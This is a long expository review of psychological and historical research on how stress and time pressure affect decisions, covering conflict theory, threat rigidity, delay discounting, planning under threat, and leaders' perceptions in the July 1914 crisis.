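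In a 2012 study of cooperation, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people gave more money to a common project when they had to decide quickly than when they had to wait. *Registered Replication Report* (2017), by Samantha Bouwmeester, Peter Verkoeijen and colleagues, combined 21 attempts to repeat the finding. Among people who kept to the time limits, the hurried group gave 10.37 percentage points more, compared with 15.31 in the original study. When the analysis included everyone, time pressure had little or no effect, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

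Excluding people who did not follow the timing instructions had made the two groups less alike, because the hurried group lost its slow deciders and the delayed group lost its quick ones. Bouwmeester and colleagues concluded that the results were consistent with selection bias and no causal effect. Rand replied that they were also compatible with a real effect (Medical Xpress, 2017) and offered further analyses to support one. Including people who ignored the time limit can hide a real effect, since some of the hurried group did not hurry. Comparing everyone is still safer, because only that comparison keeps the groups as they were randomly assigned.

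The experiments at Duke and in Melbourne largely avoided this problem because participants whose time ran out still had to answer. However, Doroc and colleagues based their main results on people whose cortisol rose, and Kocher and colleagues warn that this is a similar kind of selection. Experiments that put time limits on choices made with AI advice need the same check.

Selection also affects who makes decisions outside the laboratory. People who cope badly with deadlines may avoid jobs that are full of them, so leaders may handle time pressure better than a random group of students would. But governments may choose advisers for the careful judgement they show when they have plenty of time. In the Munich study, the most careful people were the most likely to run out of time, and tests of reasoning and personality only modestly predicted who would perform well under a deadline.

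## Whether stress reduces the alternatives people consider

A deadline can leave options unexamined even when the decision-maker is calm. Stress researchers also claim that stressed people choose before examining all the available alternatives, even when they have time to continue, a pattern they call premature closure. If they are right, giving leaders more time may not be enough to make them consider more options.

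The best-known theory behind the claim that stress reduces the alternatives people consider is the conflict theory that the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann published in 1977. The conflict is within a person who is inclined both to accept and to reject a course of action. Janis and Mann held that important decisions are stressful in themselves, because people expect to sacrifice some of their goals whatever they choose. They expected search to follow the inverted U, with people searching most thoroughly under moderate stress. Tait (1986), in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, summarises the theory and reports one of the few direct tests of it.

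### Four questions about a hard choice

In Janis and Mann's theory, how someone decides depends on the answers to four questions, taken in order. The first "no" settles the matter.

| Question | What a person does if the answer is no | Janis and Mann's term |
|---|---|---|
| Are the risks serious if I carry on as I am? | Carries on without looking at alternatives | Unconflicted adherence |
| Are the risks serious if I change? | Takes the most obvious alternative | Unconflicted change |
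| Can I realistically hope to find something better? | Avoids the problem | Defensive avoidance |
| Is there enough time to search and deliberate? | Searches in near panic and seizes on a quick way out | Hypervigilance |

Someone who answers yes to all four is vigilant, and searches thoroughly before choosing.

Suppose an ambassador learns that rebels are advancing on the capital. If they seem unlikely to reach it, she keeps the embassy open and considers no alternatives. If they may well reach it but the airport is safe, she flies the staff out without comparing other ways to protect them. The conflict begins when staying and leaving both look dangerous.

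If a decision-maker facing two bad options sees no hope of a better one, she will avoid the problem. She may put the decision off, pass it to the foreign ministry, or exaggerate the merits of the less bad option. If she thinks a better option exists but expects to run out of time, she becomes hypervigilant. She looks briefly at the most obvious alternatives and takes the first that promises escape, perhaps a convoy whose route nobody has checked. A later deadline might help her if she is hypervigilant, but if she is avoiding the problem, it would only give her longer to procrastinate.

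Considering many alternatives is only part of what Janis and Mann meant by vigilance. Their seven criteria also include taking in unwelcome information, reconsidering options rejected earlier, and planning for what could go wrong. A leader could consider many options and still fail to meet most of the criteria.

Janis and Mann based the theory on research into how people react to warnings of floods, tornadoes, air raids and serious illness, then extended it to any decision with at least one mildly worrying consequence. The evidence for this extension was thin. Much of it consisted of interpretations of past failures, such as Admiral Kimmel's at Pearl Harbor, and Janis and Mann acknowledged that nobody had yet designed a study as a decisive test. In one of their experiments, students chose between a nasty taste and a loud noise, and their heart rates peaked as they announced the choice. Janis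 and Mann concluded that having to decide is stressful. Tait points out that the prospect of the taste or the noise explains the result equally well.

Tait found only one earlier attempt to test the theory. In 1982, Perry, Lindell and Green published interviews with 230 people who lived at three distances from Mount St Helens while it threatened to erupt. They expected those nearest the volcano to feel most at risk, but perceived risk was about the same at every distance, so they could not compare low stress with high. They still claimed support for the theory because everyone seemed worried and was looking for information, a conclusion Tait rightly dismissed.

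### An experiment with no deadline

Giora Keinan tested premature closure more directly in an experiment published in 1987. In it, 101 undergraduates aged 20 to 40 solved multiple-choice analogies on a computer. One group faced a stressor they could control, another faced one they could not, and a third faced none. Nobody had a time limit. The computer showed Keinan which answer choices students looked at before responding, and in what order.

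Students in both stressed groups were more likely to answer before they had looked at every alternative, and they scanned them less systematically. Having control over the stressor made no difference. How students scanned the alternatives also correlated with whether they answered correctly.

Because there was no deadline, lack of time cannot explain why the stressed students stopped early. This makes the experiment some of the best evidence for premature closure, but it doesn't fit Janis and Mann's theory well, because in that theory people become hypervigilant when they expect to run out of time. Perhaps the students hurried because they wanted an unpleasant session to end. A leader might hurry for the same reason, and the remedy would then be to relieve the stress rather than extend the deadline. The correlation between haphazard scanning and wrong answers is also weaker evidence of harm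 than it looks, since being bad at analogies might have caused both.

Klein and Baradell (1993), in *Relationship of life stress and body consciousness to hypervigilant decision making*, gave Keinan's task to 61 students. They studied stress from events in the students' own lives rather than stress created in the laboratory. More anxious students performed worse. Among students who paid little attention to their own bodily sensations, however, life stress was only weakly related to how well they decided or how they reached their decisions. The study is a partial follow-up rather than a replication, because the researchers did not control which students were anxious, and some may have become anxious because they were doing badly on the task.

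Other experiments suggest that stress does not always cause premature closure. Stress did not clearly reduce how much people looked at in either the first Kraków experiment or the Melbourne one.

Some of this variation may depend on whether people think they can cope. *Decisions Under Distress* describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to receive encouraging or discouraging feedback. The encouraging feedback was meant to produce "challenge", in which a task seems demanding but manageable, and the discouraging feedback "threat", in which it seems too much. People under threat adjusted their first guesses less. This fits Janis and Mann's emphasis on hope, though adjusting a guess is only loosely comparable to looking for another option.

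### Where to build a factory

Tait wanted to know whether the theory held for real decisions with large consequences. In 1984 she sent questionnaires to executives of about 950 manufacturing companies in Michigan and received 438 replies. Her main sample was the 263 executives whose companies had recently opened or expanded a plant, or planned to do so soon. They rated how stressful, rushed, risky and important the decision had been. Tait added the four ratings and used the total to divide the executives into three groups of about equal size.

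The table gives the average for each group on four measures of vigilance. Higher numbers mean more vigilance.

| Measure | Low stress | Moderate stress | High stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative sites considered | 3.17 | 3.67 | 2.92 |
| Attributes of sites researched | 10.83 | 12.33 | 9.76 |
| Estimating risks and costs (rating) | 3.49 | 3.81 | 4.10 |
| Re-examining alternatives (rating) | 2.60 | 2.69 | 3.34 |

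The number of sites executives considered weakly followed the curve that Janis and Mann predicted. Highly stressed executives considered 0.75 fewer sites than moderately stressed ones, about a third of a standard deviation, but the curve was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The number of attributes followed a similar curve, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Contrary to the theory, executives under more stress reported putting more effort into estimating risks and re-examining alternatives, with no decline at the highest stress levels. Tait suspected that some of this effort was unproductive brooding over clearly bad options.

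Executives who considered more sites did not make noticeably better decisions. They were no more satisfied with the outcome, and their opinions of the locations matched published data no more closely. Accuracy was related only to the number of attributes they researched, which stress did not reliably affect.

The survey's stress score includes feeling rushed, so the results cannot show whether executives considered fewer sites because they were anxious or because they were short of time. The score also leaves out hope, because Tait dropped the rating of how confident executives had been of finding the best solution after it proved almost unrelated to the others. In Janis and Mann's theory, whether people avoid the decision or search further depends on hope, so the survey is a better test of the general inverted U than of their four questions.

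A lack of alternatives may also cause stress, rather than result from it. Tait suggested that the decision might have been stressful because there were too few workable sites. In a 1982 experiment that she cites, managers felt more strain when a case study contained more alternatives, so too many options may be stressful as well.

The executives were also recalling decisions up to five years old, and few can have felt anything like the fear of war. The management researcher Ramon Aldag argued in a 1980 review of Janis and Mann's book that business decisions rarely cause enough stress to impair judgement. If he is right, Tait's high-stress group may have been only moderately stressed compared with people in a crisis. The survey is therefore a reason to doubt that the theory applies to important decisions in general, but it is weaker evidence about emergencies.

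### Groups that close ranks

Leaders seldom decide alone, and Janis thought that groups had their own form of defensive avoidance, which he called groupthink. In groupthink, members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. They discuss only a few options, ignore new information about the risks of the option they prefer, and do not reconsider those they have rejected.

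*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) found the evidence for groupthink mixed. In a 1977 experiment by Flowers, teams of students dealt with a staffing problem at a school. Teams whose leaders pressed for their own solution proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Whether the members already knew each other made no difference, although Janis considered cohesion essential to groupthink. Flowers did not vary stress, so the experiment shows how a domineering leader can shorten the list of options even in a calm group.

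Premature closure is hard to spot afterwards. In a study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, Esser and Lindoerfer found that signs of groupthink became relatively more common in the last 24 hours before the launch. Aldag and Fuller objected that this could simply be a group converging on a decision. Every group that makes a decision must stop discussing alternatives at some point, so to show premature closure, a historian has to show that the group stopped too soon.

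In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed a broader theory covering individuals, groups and organisations. Amabile and Conti (1999) summarise its definition of a threat as an outside event that people expect to harm their vital interests. Staw and colleagues argued that under threat, people take in less information through fewer channels, and control passes to fewer people higher up. Both changes push the organisation towards its dominant response, the one it has practised most. A foreign ministry under threat might stop consulting its regional experts, leave the matter to the minister and two aides, and fall back on an existing war plan.

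Janis and Mann describe avoidant decision-makers who pass responsibility to someone else, while in threat rigidity the people at the top take on more of it. Both can happen at once if junior officials are glad to pass hard choices upwards. Those choices would then be made by a small group at the top, who would be under the most stress and have the fewest people to suggest alternatives.

Staw and colleagues based their case on a review of earlier research, much of it on individuals and small groups, rather than on new data. Later tests on organisations have had mixed results. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* (2001) separated the aspects of threat relevant to threat rigidity from those relevant to prospect theory, in which people facing losses tend to take more risks. Threats affected organisations' actions as earlier work predicted, but opportunities did not.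 *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?* disputes the common view that established firms cling to old technology when a new one threatens them, and argues that they respond actively and often inventively.

Researchers disagree partly because they have used the theory loosely. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed four decades of work and found that many studies departed from the theory's assumptions and core arguments. They called for research on which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions. Studies of firms offer only limited guidance on crises, because a firm may have several years to respond to digital cameras, while a cabinet may have several hours to respond to an attack.

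### Clinging to one choice or jumping between several

Laycock (2025), in *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat*, ran experiments on individuals that partly contradict threat rigidity. In a virtual world where danger was part of the task and not just a distraction from it, people under threat took longer to improve and ended with lower scores, which fits the theory. But they were also less likely to stick with a given choice and responded more to short-term rewards, which is the opposite of what would be expected if they were falling back on a dominant response.

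Laycock then used a task in which people had to learn from experience which option was better, while the better option could change. He described their behaviour with a learning rate and an "inverse temperature". In a standard model of this kind, a person updates the estimated value of an option after each result:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

The inverse temperature, β, governs how strongly the person favours the option that currently looks better. With two options, A and B:

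probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (estimate of A − estimate of B)))

Threat raised both the learning rate and β. Suppose two people estimate option A at 0.6 and option B at 0.4. The calm person has a learning rate of 0.1 and a β of 2, while the threatened person has a learning rate of 0.5 and a β of 10. These differences are probably larger than a real experiment would find. Both people try A and it fails, which counts as a result of 0.

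| Person | Chance of choosing A before the failure | New estimate of A | Chance of choosing A after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 60% | 0.54 | 57% |
| Threatened | 88% | 0.30 | 27% |

At first, a threatened person who favors option A hardly considers option B, which looks like rigidity. After one failure, the same person mostly abandons A. This is a good response if A has become worse, but a poor one if A failed through bad luck. In a crisis, a leader could drop a sound diplomatic approach because of one hostile reply. People under threat may therefore give less thought to alternatives at any one moment but still try more of them over time.

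Laycock also studied how military training affected people's motivation to deal with complex problems. The results suggested that fear of a bad evaluation might make people less willing to deal with such problems, and that training designed to help them learn could reduce this risk.

### When one option is enough

Some psychologists reject the assumption that considering fewer alternatives is a defect. In 1997, Joan Johnston, James Driskell and Eduardo Salas published an experiment comparing two methods of decision-making on a simulated naval task, in which participants had to identify unknown contacts on a radar screen. Some used a "vigilant" method, going through the information systematically before deciding. Others used a "hypervigilant" method, looking only at the information they thought they needed. The hypervigilant method produced better decisions under both normal and stressful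 conditions. Johnston and colleagues concluded that it can suit the demands of a realistic task and need not be a sign of faulty thinking.

This is good evidence that quick, selective search can work, but it does not show that panic helps. In Janis and Mann's theory, a hypervigilant person is losing hope of finding a solution in time, whereas these participants were following a method. The radar task also supplied the possible answers, but a government deciding how to respond to an attack has to think of the options as well as choose between them. If it used a method that works for sorting radar contacts, it might never think of the best response.

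A related defence comes from research on experts by the psychologist Gary Klein (not the Klein of the analogies study). *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) collects work on how people decide in realistic settings. In one chapter, Beach and Lipshitz argue that classical decision theory, whose ideal is to compare all the options, is the wrong standard for judging most human decisions.

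Klein studied fire commanders, who often made good decisions without comparing options. He called this recognition-primed decision-making. A commander recognises a fire as a familiar type, and a typical response comes to mind. The commander imagines carrying it out and, if nothing seems likely to go wrong, gives the order. Otherwise, the commander adjusts the plan or considers the next option.

This resembles the rule of accepting the first option that meets a minimum on every attribute, which did badly in the simulations by Payne and colleagues. The difference is that those options came in no useful order, while an expert's first idea is usually one of the better ones. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If the values of possible options are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best of *k* options picked at random is worth on average:

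100 × *k* ÷ (*k* + 1)

The best option a novice considers is worth 50 on average if they consider one, 67 if they consider two, 75 for three and 80 for four. An expert whose first idea is worth 80 on average therefore does as well with one option as a novice who compares four, and has more time left to act. The gain from each extra option shrinks quickly, which may help explain why the executives in Tait's survey who considered more sites did not make noticeably better decisions.

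However, experts have to learn to have good first ideas, which requires situations that resemble each other and prompt, reliable feedback. Fire commanders have both, since they attend many fires and can usually see within minutes whether the water is working. Heads of government rarely get such practice, and if a nuclear confrontation ends peacefully, they may never find out whether the reason was their own firmness, the other side's caution or luck.

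In a novel situation, the first idea may be no better than a random one. In the calculation above, a leader who takes that idea gets 50 points on average, 30 fewer than one who compares four options. Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede (2009), in *Reexamining threat rigidity*, also warn that falling back on familiar responses can do harm when an emergency is new or unusually large.

Many crises combine familiar and novel problems. A naval officer who has tracked hundreds of aircraft may be right to trust a first impression of what a radar contact is, while the president who receives the report has never had to decide whether to shoot one down. The greatest danger is a new situation that looks like a familiar one, because the leader will feel as confident as a fire commander at a routine fire and see no reason to look for a second option.

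## Whether stress shortens time horizons

Researchers often claim that stress shortens people's time horizons, meaning how far ahead they consider the consequences of a decision. Suppose a president whose capital is under bombardment accepts a ceasefire that leaves the enemy free to rearm. The president may care less than usual about peace in five years, may not have thought about rearmament, or may have weighed it carefully and rightly decided that stopping the bombs came first. An observer might call the decision short-sighted in all three cases, but a calm president could well make the same choice for the third reason.

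### Money now or money later

Most experiments on stress and time horizons measure delay discounting, which means valuing a reward less the longer one must wait for it. Psychologists offer people choices such as 20 euros now or 40 euros in a month, and vary the amounts and delays until they find the points at which a person has no preference. They then fit a curve to those points:

SV = A/(1 + kD)

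SV is the subjective value of the delayed reward, or what it is worth to the person today. A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay in days, and k is the person's discount rate. For someone with a k of 0.01, 100 euros in 30 days is worth 100/1.3, or 76.9 euros today. For someone with a k of 0.05, it is worth 100/2.5, or 40 euros. If both were offered 50 euros today instead, the first person would wait and the second would take the 50 euros.

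If stress makes people value later rewards less, it should raise k. Paul Forbes and colleagues expected this result when they pooled 11 experiments with 1,097 participants in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (2024). The experiments gave 14 estimates because some reported separate results for different groups. The table shows the standardized difference between stressed and unstressed people. A negative number means that stress made people less willing to wait.

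| Estimates included | Effect of stress | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 | −0.18 | −0.57 to 0.20 |
| All but one outlier | −0.03 | −0.17 to 0.11 |
| Social stressors (9) | −0.06 | −0.55 to 0.43 |
| Mixed social and physical stressors (3) | −0.04 | −0.74 to 0.66 |
| Physical stressors (2) | −0.88 | −1.81 to 0.05 |

Forbes and colleagues found no overall effect, but the interval is wide. If the true effect were −0.57, the average stressed person would be more impatient than about 72 per cent of unstressed people, which could matter a great deal. If it were 0.20, stress would make people slightly more patient.

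Much of the uncertainty comes from a Chinese experiment with 60 people, in which those who put a hand in cold water became much more impatient. Without this experiment, the interval rules out anything larger than a small average effect. However, an unusual result alone does not justify discarding a study, and pain may affect people differently from the fear of being judged. The experiment provides one of only two estimates that involve purely physical stress.

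An average near zero can also result from opposite effects in different people. In one of the pooled experiments, men who generally found their lives stressful became more patient under acute stress, while the other men became less patient.

A newer experiment also found no effect. In *Time Preferences under Stress*, Cheung, Je and colleagues (2025) asked male students in Sydney how much money they would accept sooner in place of $30 later, with delays of up to 180 days. The students answered before and after a group version of the Trier test. The test clearly raised their stress, but it didn't change their general patience or how strongly they favoured being paid today over any later date.

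### Why an earlier review found the opposite

In 2014, Fields and colleagues reported a moderate to large link between stress and discounting across 16 studies, but only a minority of those studies put people under stress and compared them with a control group. Others used questionnaires about life stress or past hardship. People with little money tend to report more stress and also to discount the future more, so stress and discounting could be correlated even if stress had no effect on choices.

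King, Rockwell and colleagues (2026), in *Examining relationships between delay and probability discounting and perceived stress*, tried to reduce the influence of income differences by surveying 222 Americans with household incomes of at least $100,000. People who reported more stress over the past month discounted a hypothetical $100 slightly more. A one-standard-deviation increase in stress went with a 0.16-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the discount rate. Stress was not clearly linked to how much people discounted a hypothetical $10,000. Differences in income may therefore explain part of the link in the 2014 review, and the remaining link among well-off people is weak.

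King and colleagues point out that laboratory stressors such as public speaking are mild and brief, whereas questionnaires measure strain that builds up over time. Both reviews could therefore be right about the kind of stress they covered. A leader several months into a war may have more in common with a chronically stressed survey respondent than with a student who has just given a speech. However, the surveys cannot show that strain causes impatience.

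### What choices about money leave out

Even a precise estimate of the discount rate, k, would be weak evidence of a leader's foresight. In the pooled experiments, researchers offered participants small personal rewards after delays of about a year at most and told them exactly what they would get and when. A leader choosing an ally has to work out what might follow over many years, and most of the consequences fall on other people.

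Discount rates also depend heavily on the amount at stake. In the survey by King and colleagues, the typical rate for $100 was more than four times the rate for $10,000 among the same people. The length of the delay matters too. Lukinova and Erlich (2026), in *Willingness to wait covaries with endogenous variation in cortisol*, followed 34 working adults in Shanghai over several weeks. Their willingness to wait varied with natural changes in their cortisol when the delay was seconds, but not when it was days. It would be a large leap from seconds or days to a danger several years away.

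Choosing the sooner outcome can be far-sighted when the outcome is a loss. To someone with a k of 0.05, a 100-euro fine due in 30 days feels like losing only 40 euros today, so this person would turn down an offer to settle it now for 50 euros. Someone with a k of 0.01 would accept, because the later fine feels like losing 76.9 euros today. If stress simply makes people short-sighted, it should make them postpone losses and unpleasant work.

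Haushofer, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Stress may increase choice of sooner outcomes, but not temporal discounting*, tested this with 578 people from informal settlements in Nairobi. Some went through the Trier test and others took hydrocortisone, cortisol in pill form, while control groups did a non-stressful version of the test or took a placebo. Stress and the drug both made people somewhat more likely to choose the smaller, sooner outcome, whether it was a payment, a loss or a tedious task. Haushofer and colleagues call the result tentative. It was statistically significant only when they treated participants as independent, although everyone who came for the Trier test on a given day was in the same condition.

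If the result is real, stressed people may want to get things over with, as Keinan's students perhaps did when they rushed their analogies. A leader who felt this way might strike early or sign a poor agreement to end the uncertainty. That could be a serious mistake, but reminding the leader more often of the distant future might not prevent it.

A mock interview may be the wrong kind of stress to affect choices about money. Cheung and colleagues mention a 2018 experiment in which a competitive economic game changed people's discounting but social and physical stressors did not. But when Haushofer and colleagues used such a game in Nairobi, it did not measurably raise cortisol or self-reported stress, so something other than stress may explain the 2018 result.

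### Raising stress hormones with drugs

Drug experiments can separate the body's fast and slow responses to stress. *Do stress hormones influence choice?* (Sarmiento, Ríos-Flórez et al., 2024) reviewed such experiments on several types of decision, but only three experiments measured delay discounting.

| Drug | What it does | Participants | Effect on discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yohimbine | Raises noradrenaline | 42 | None found |
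| Propranolol | Blocks some effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline | 37 | None found |
| Hydrocortisone | Raises cortisol | 78 men | Strong preference for sooner rewards after 15 minutes, none found after 195 minutes |

The hydrocortisone result from Riis-Vestergaard (2018) fits the shift Krugers and Joëls described, from simple strategies soon after stress to more flexible thinking later. But the Trier test also raises cortisol and has no consistent effect on discounting. Forbes and colleagues suggest that noradrenaline may counteract cortisol when the body releases both. They also cite an experiment that found no effect in people tested either straight after a stressor or 20 minutes later, so a poorly timed test is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

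Sarmiento and colleagues warn against equating the effects of these drugs with those of stress, partly because people who take them often do not feel stressed. The review includes only one small experiment per drug, so its evidence can suggest that cortisol briefly makes people impatient but cannot establish that stress does.

### Planning a route under threat

The evidence that stress impairs planning is more direct. In a discounting experiment, the later reward is on the screen, so participants do not have to imagine it. In an experiment published in 2020, Thackery Brown, Stephanie Gagnon and Anthony Wagner gave people a task in which they had to work out for themselves what lay ahead. Neuroscience News' *Stress thwarts ability to plan ahead by disrupting how we use memory* describes the experiment.

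Participants first learned winding routes through a dozen virtual towns. The researchers then placed them on a familiar route and told them to reach a goal. The fastest way there was a shortcut they had never used. The researchers warned some participants that they might receive a mild electric shock along the way, however well they did. Those participants took fewer shortcuts than the others and relied more on the routes they knew. Brain scans from just before they set off showed less activity in the hippocampus, which helps people recall past events and imagine future ones. The scans also showed weaker signs that they were mentally rehearsing the places ahead.

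The harm may not last. Gagnon's thesis, *The effects of acute stress on episodic retrieval and prospection* (2017), which contains an earlier account of the navigation work, reports that stressed participants recovered when given a second chance to reach the same goals. They may have become used to the threat, or learned enough from the first attempt to need less planning.

Other studies of navigation have produced conflicting results. In *Stress affects navigation strategies in immersive virtual reality*, 48 people explored a virtual maze, and those under stress were less likely to take a shortcut. But the stressful version had darkness, threatening music, a 20-second limit and fog that hid distant parts of the maze, so people may have missed shortcuts because they could not see where the shortcuts led. Boone (2024) found that acute stress did not impair people's choice of route or their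 efficiency. However, Boone studied the slower cortisol response, whereas participants in the 2020 experiment planned while expecting a shock, which is closer to the position of a leader waiting for an attack.

In a brain-imaging experiment with 40 people, those who had taken cortisol found their way less well (Ruhr University Bochum, 2026). The task tested how well people kept track of their own position as they moved, which is only one of the abilities needed to plan a route.

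Finding a shortcut is also very different from foreseeing the effects of a treaty. Forbes and colleagues cite a more relevant 2023 study, in which larger rises in cortisol after a stressor were associated with poorer mental simulation of future events. This correlation is weaker evidence of causation than the navigation experiment, which used the threat of shock.

Stress does not impair every kind of anticipation. Forbes and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to learn from experience which choices were better in the long run, and stressed participants made those choices more often than the control group. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2026) reported in *Stress drives the hippocampus to prioritize statistical prediction over episodic encoding* that stress favoured learning patterns that help predict events over storing individual experiences. A stressed officer might therefore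 learn quickly that shelling tends to follow drone flights, but struggle to picture how a ceasefire could break down in a year's time.

If stress makes it harder to imagine the future, it should arguably increase discounting, because people become more patient when they picture themselves in the future. Forbes and colleagues suggest that stress may also make the immediate reward less appealing, and that the two effects cancel out. A simpler explanation may be that participants have much less to imagine once the experimenter has stated the amount and the date.

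### A war tomorrow and a risk in five years

People under threat may also have good reason to favour the present. *Fears, Family, and Finances* reports that some psychologists think it can be best to choose immediate rewards when the environment is dangerous or uncertain. Similarly, Lukinova and Erlich explain that economists have a model of discounting in which waiting carries a constant chance of losing the reward. Suppose someone is perfectly patient but thinks there is a 3 per cent chance each day that their debtor will flee the country. They would value 100 euros due in 30 days at 100 × 0.97³⁰, or about 40 euros. The impatient person with a k of 0.05 would value it the same, so a researcher cannot tell from a single choice which of them is short-sighted.

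The same difficulty arises with a leader who ignores a risk five years away because war may begin tomorrow. Suppose the war would kill 100,000 people, and the leader's full attention this week would lower its chance by 2 percentage points, saving 2,000 lives on average. A report also warns that an ally's nuclear programme could produce a weapon in five years, which might lead to a war that kills a million. If putting the report aside for a week raises the chance of that war by 0.01 percentage points, the delay causes 100 deaths on average. The leader is right to put it aside, even if a life in five years matters as much as one today. Waiting would be harder to defend if the risk grew quickly, as it might if the leader postponed testing an AI system that the armed forces were already using.

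Suppose the ally offers troops to deter tomorrow's attack in return for technology that would help the ally build the weapon. The troops also lower the chance of war by 2 percentage points, but the technology raises the chance of the nuclear war by 1 point, which means 10,000 more deaths on average. The leader cannot take the technology back after the crisis. On these figures, accepting is a mistake unless a life in five years counts for less than a fifth of a life today.

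A historian who wants to show that a real leader made this kind of error needs evidence that the later danger was foreseeable at the time, and that the leader, by their own standards, would have decided differently if they had taken it into account. A later disaster is not enough, because the leader may have taken a reasonable gamble and lost. Meeting records are more useful. If the leader mentioned the distant risk and arranged to return to it, that suggests they deliberately put the immediate problem first. If nobody raised the risk despite a clear warning, they probably overlooked it.

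An approaching election or a lack of time can also shorten a leader's horizon, so attributing a shorter horizon to stress requires a comparison, ideally with calmer people who had the same information and deadline. Ole Holsti found that European leaders in 1914 concentrated more on the near future as stress rose, but this finding is hard to interpret because war was imminent.

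## What records of real crises show about leaders

Nobody measured the cortisol of the European leaders who went to war in 1914, so researchers have to infer those leaders' stress from what they wrote and said, as in almost every other real crisis. Telegrams, minutes, speeches and memoirs record experienced leaders making decisions with many lives at stake, which no experiment can reproduce, but they are a poor guide to how anxious those leaders were.

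### Inferring stress from documents

In content analysis, coders follow written rules to classify statements in documents. McCormick (1975), in *Decisions, Events and Perceptions in International Crises*, applied this method to public statements by Israeli leaders around the wars of 1967 and 1973. The coders' index of perceived threat rose sharply several days before each war and explained 82 per cent of the variance in violent conflict about five days later. The two sides' recent actions toward each other did not predict escalation in advance. McCormick also tried to measure time pressure, but the measure was too insensitive to be useful.

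People can perceive a threat without feeling stress. A leader who describes the country as in danger may be frightened or may be calmly preparing the public for war, and Israel did start the fighting in 1967. McCormick had also not yet checked for false alarms in calm periods.

Other researchers code case studies instead of original documents. For *Transboundary Crises Through the Eyes of Policymakers* (2014), pairs of trained coders read each study, and a working group settled their disagreements. The project discarded about 30 per cent of the studies, in some cases because the writer had struggled to establish how the crisis managers saw events. Policymakers saw a high threat in 77 of the 81 cases analysed, which leaves only four low-threat cases to compare them with.

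Even when a document shows that a leader felt stress, it seldom shows how much. A minister who writes that the situation is grave could be alert or close to panic. George reports that researchers have proposed looking for flustered or rapid speech, body tension, irritability and withdrawal, but typed minutes preserve few of these signs, and a calm civil servant may have drafted the minister's words. Nobody can test the inverted U without knowing how much stress a leader felt. Shapiro and Gilbert (1975) reviewed over 100 studies for the US Defense Department and listed the point where stress stops helping and starts to harm among the important questions that research had not settled.

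Treating a hasty or rigid decision as a sign of acute stress would be circular. *Understanding the Impact of Emotional Stress on Crisis Decision Making* criticises Janis and Mann for a similar circularity, because in their theory the stress comes from deliberating over the decision. The book proposes cognitive complexity as an independent measure.

### July 1914

Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia for the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914 and declared war a month later. Within another week Germany, Russia, France and Britain were at war too. In *The 1914 Case*, Holsti (1965) tested whether leaders in Austria-Hungary and these four countries saw time and their own options differently as stress rose, using content analysis of published collections of each government's diplomatic documents. Coding reliability was 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement between coders.

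To study time pressure, Holsti divided the documents into twelve periods of roughly equal volume and measured how often leaders treated time as an important factor. He then ranked the periods on this measure and tested whether those from 29 July to 4 August ranked higher than the earlier ones by more than chance would explain. With three early and three late periods, for example, the late ones would take the top three places by chance one time in 20. Such a test can show that perceptions changed in the last week, but not that stress changed them, because the real danger of war was growing at the same time.

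According to George's summary of Holsti's results, leaders mentioned time pressure more as stress rose. They also focused more on the immediate consequences of their actions than on later ones, and often disregarded or rejected information that did not fit their expectations and preferences. They thought that they and their allies had few alternatives, and fewer as the crisis went on, but that their opponents were relatively free to choose. Holsti concluded that leaders came to feel less responsible for what they did.

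The documents contain examples of this last belief. The German Kaiser told the Russian Tsar that the Tsar could still avert disaster, and he thought Britain could calm things at once with a serious word to Russia and France. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, thought mediation could begin by any method Germany liked if Germany would "press the button".

Leaders had a motive to write such things even if they did not believe them, since whoever seemed to have a choice would get the blame. They may also have been bargaining, since one tactic is to leave the opponent the last chance to prevent a disaster. Holsti acknowledged both possibilities, but found much the same pattern in the most private documents, such as the Kaiser's notes in the margins of telegrams.

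Another explanation is that the leaders really were running out of options. The political scientist Jack Levy concluded that they had some room to manoeuvre in July 1914, but not much, and that the constraints on them tightened as the crisis progressed. This explains why they felt trapped, but not why they thought their opponents were free, which would have been a mistake if all of them were trapped.

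Some of the time pressure on leaders in 1914 was imaginary. According to Holsti, no state could launch a sudden attack that would cripple an enemy's ability to strike back, but in the final week of the crisis leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could and would do so.

Leaders also missed the side effects of their own actions. When the Tsar approved plans to mobilise several military districts and the Black Sea fleet, he added the Baltic fleet by hand. None of his ministers pointed out that this was a hostile act towards Germany. The Russian Baltic fleet was no match for the German navy, but the Kaiser, apparently feeling threatened, insisted on bringing his own fleet back to Kiel. This might be an example of narrowed attention, although a calm Tsar could have made the same mistake.

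### George's table of stress effects

George drew up a table of the ways acute stress harms complex decisions. Its four groups of effects correspond closely to the findings from 1914. The last column adds the evidence from experiments.

| Effect in George's table | Findings from 1914 | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired attention: leaders overlook facts, values and options, and fall back on familiar solutions | Leaders saw few alternatives for themselves | Mixed results on how much stressed people search |
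| Rigid thinking: leaders improvise less, resist unwelcome information and decide too early | Leaders often rejected information that did not fit | Small loss of flexibility, based on few studies |
| Shortened perspective: leaders think less about the long term and about side effects | Leaders concentrated on immediate consequences | No overall effect on delay discounting, but some evidence of poorer planning |
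| Shifting the burden: leaders think only the opponent can prevent disaster | Leaders thought opponents were relatively free | Most have no opponent |

The first two columns match, but this is weaker support than it looks because they are not independent. George and Holsti had reviewed the research together in 1975, and George offered the 1914 study as evidence for many of the effects in the table. The fourth effect depends more than the others on the historical record. It may also be the most dangerous in a confrontation between nuclear powers, because two governments that each expect the other to back down may both wait too long.

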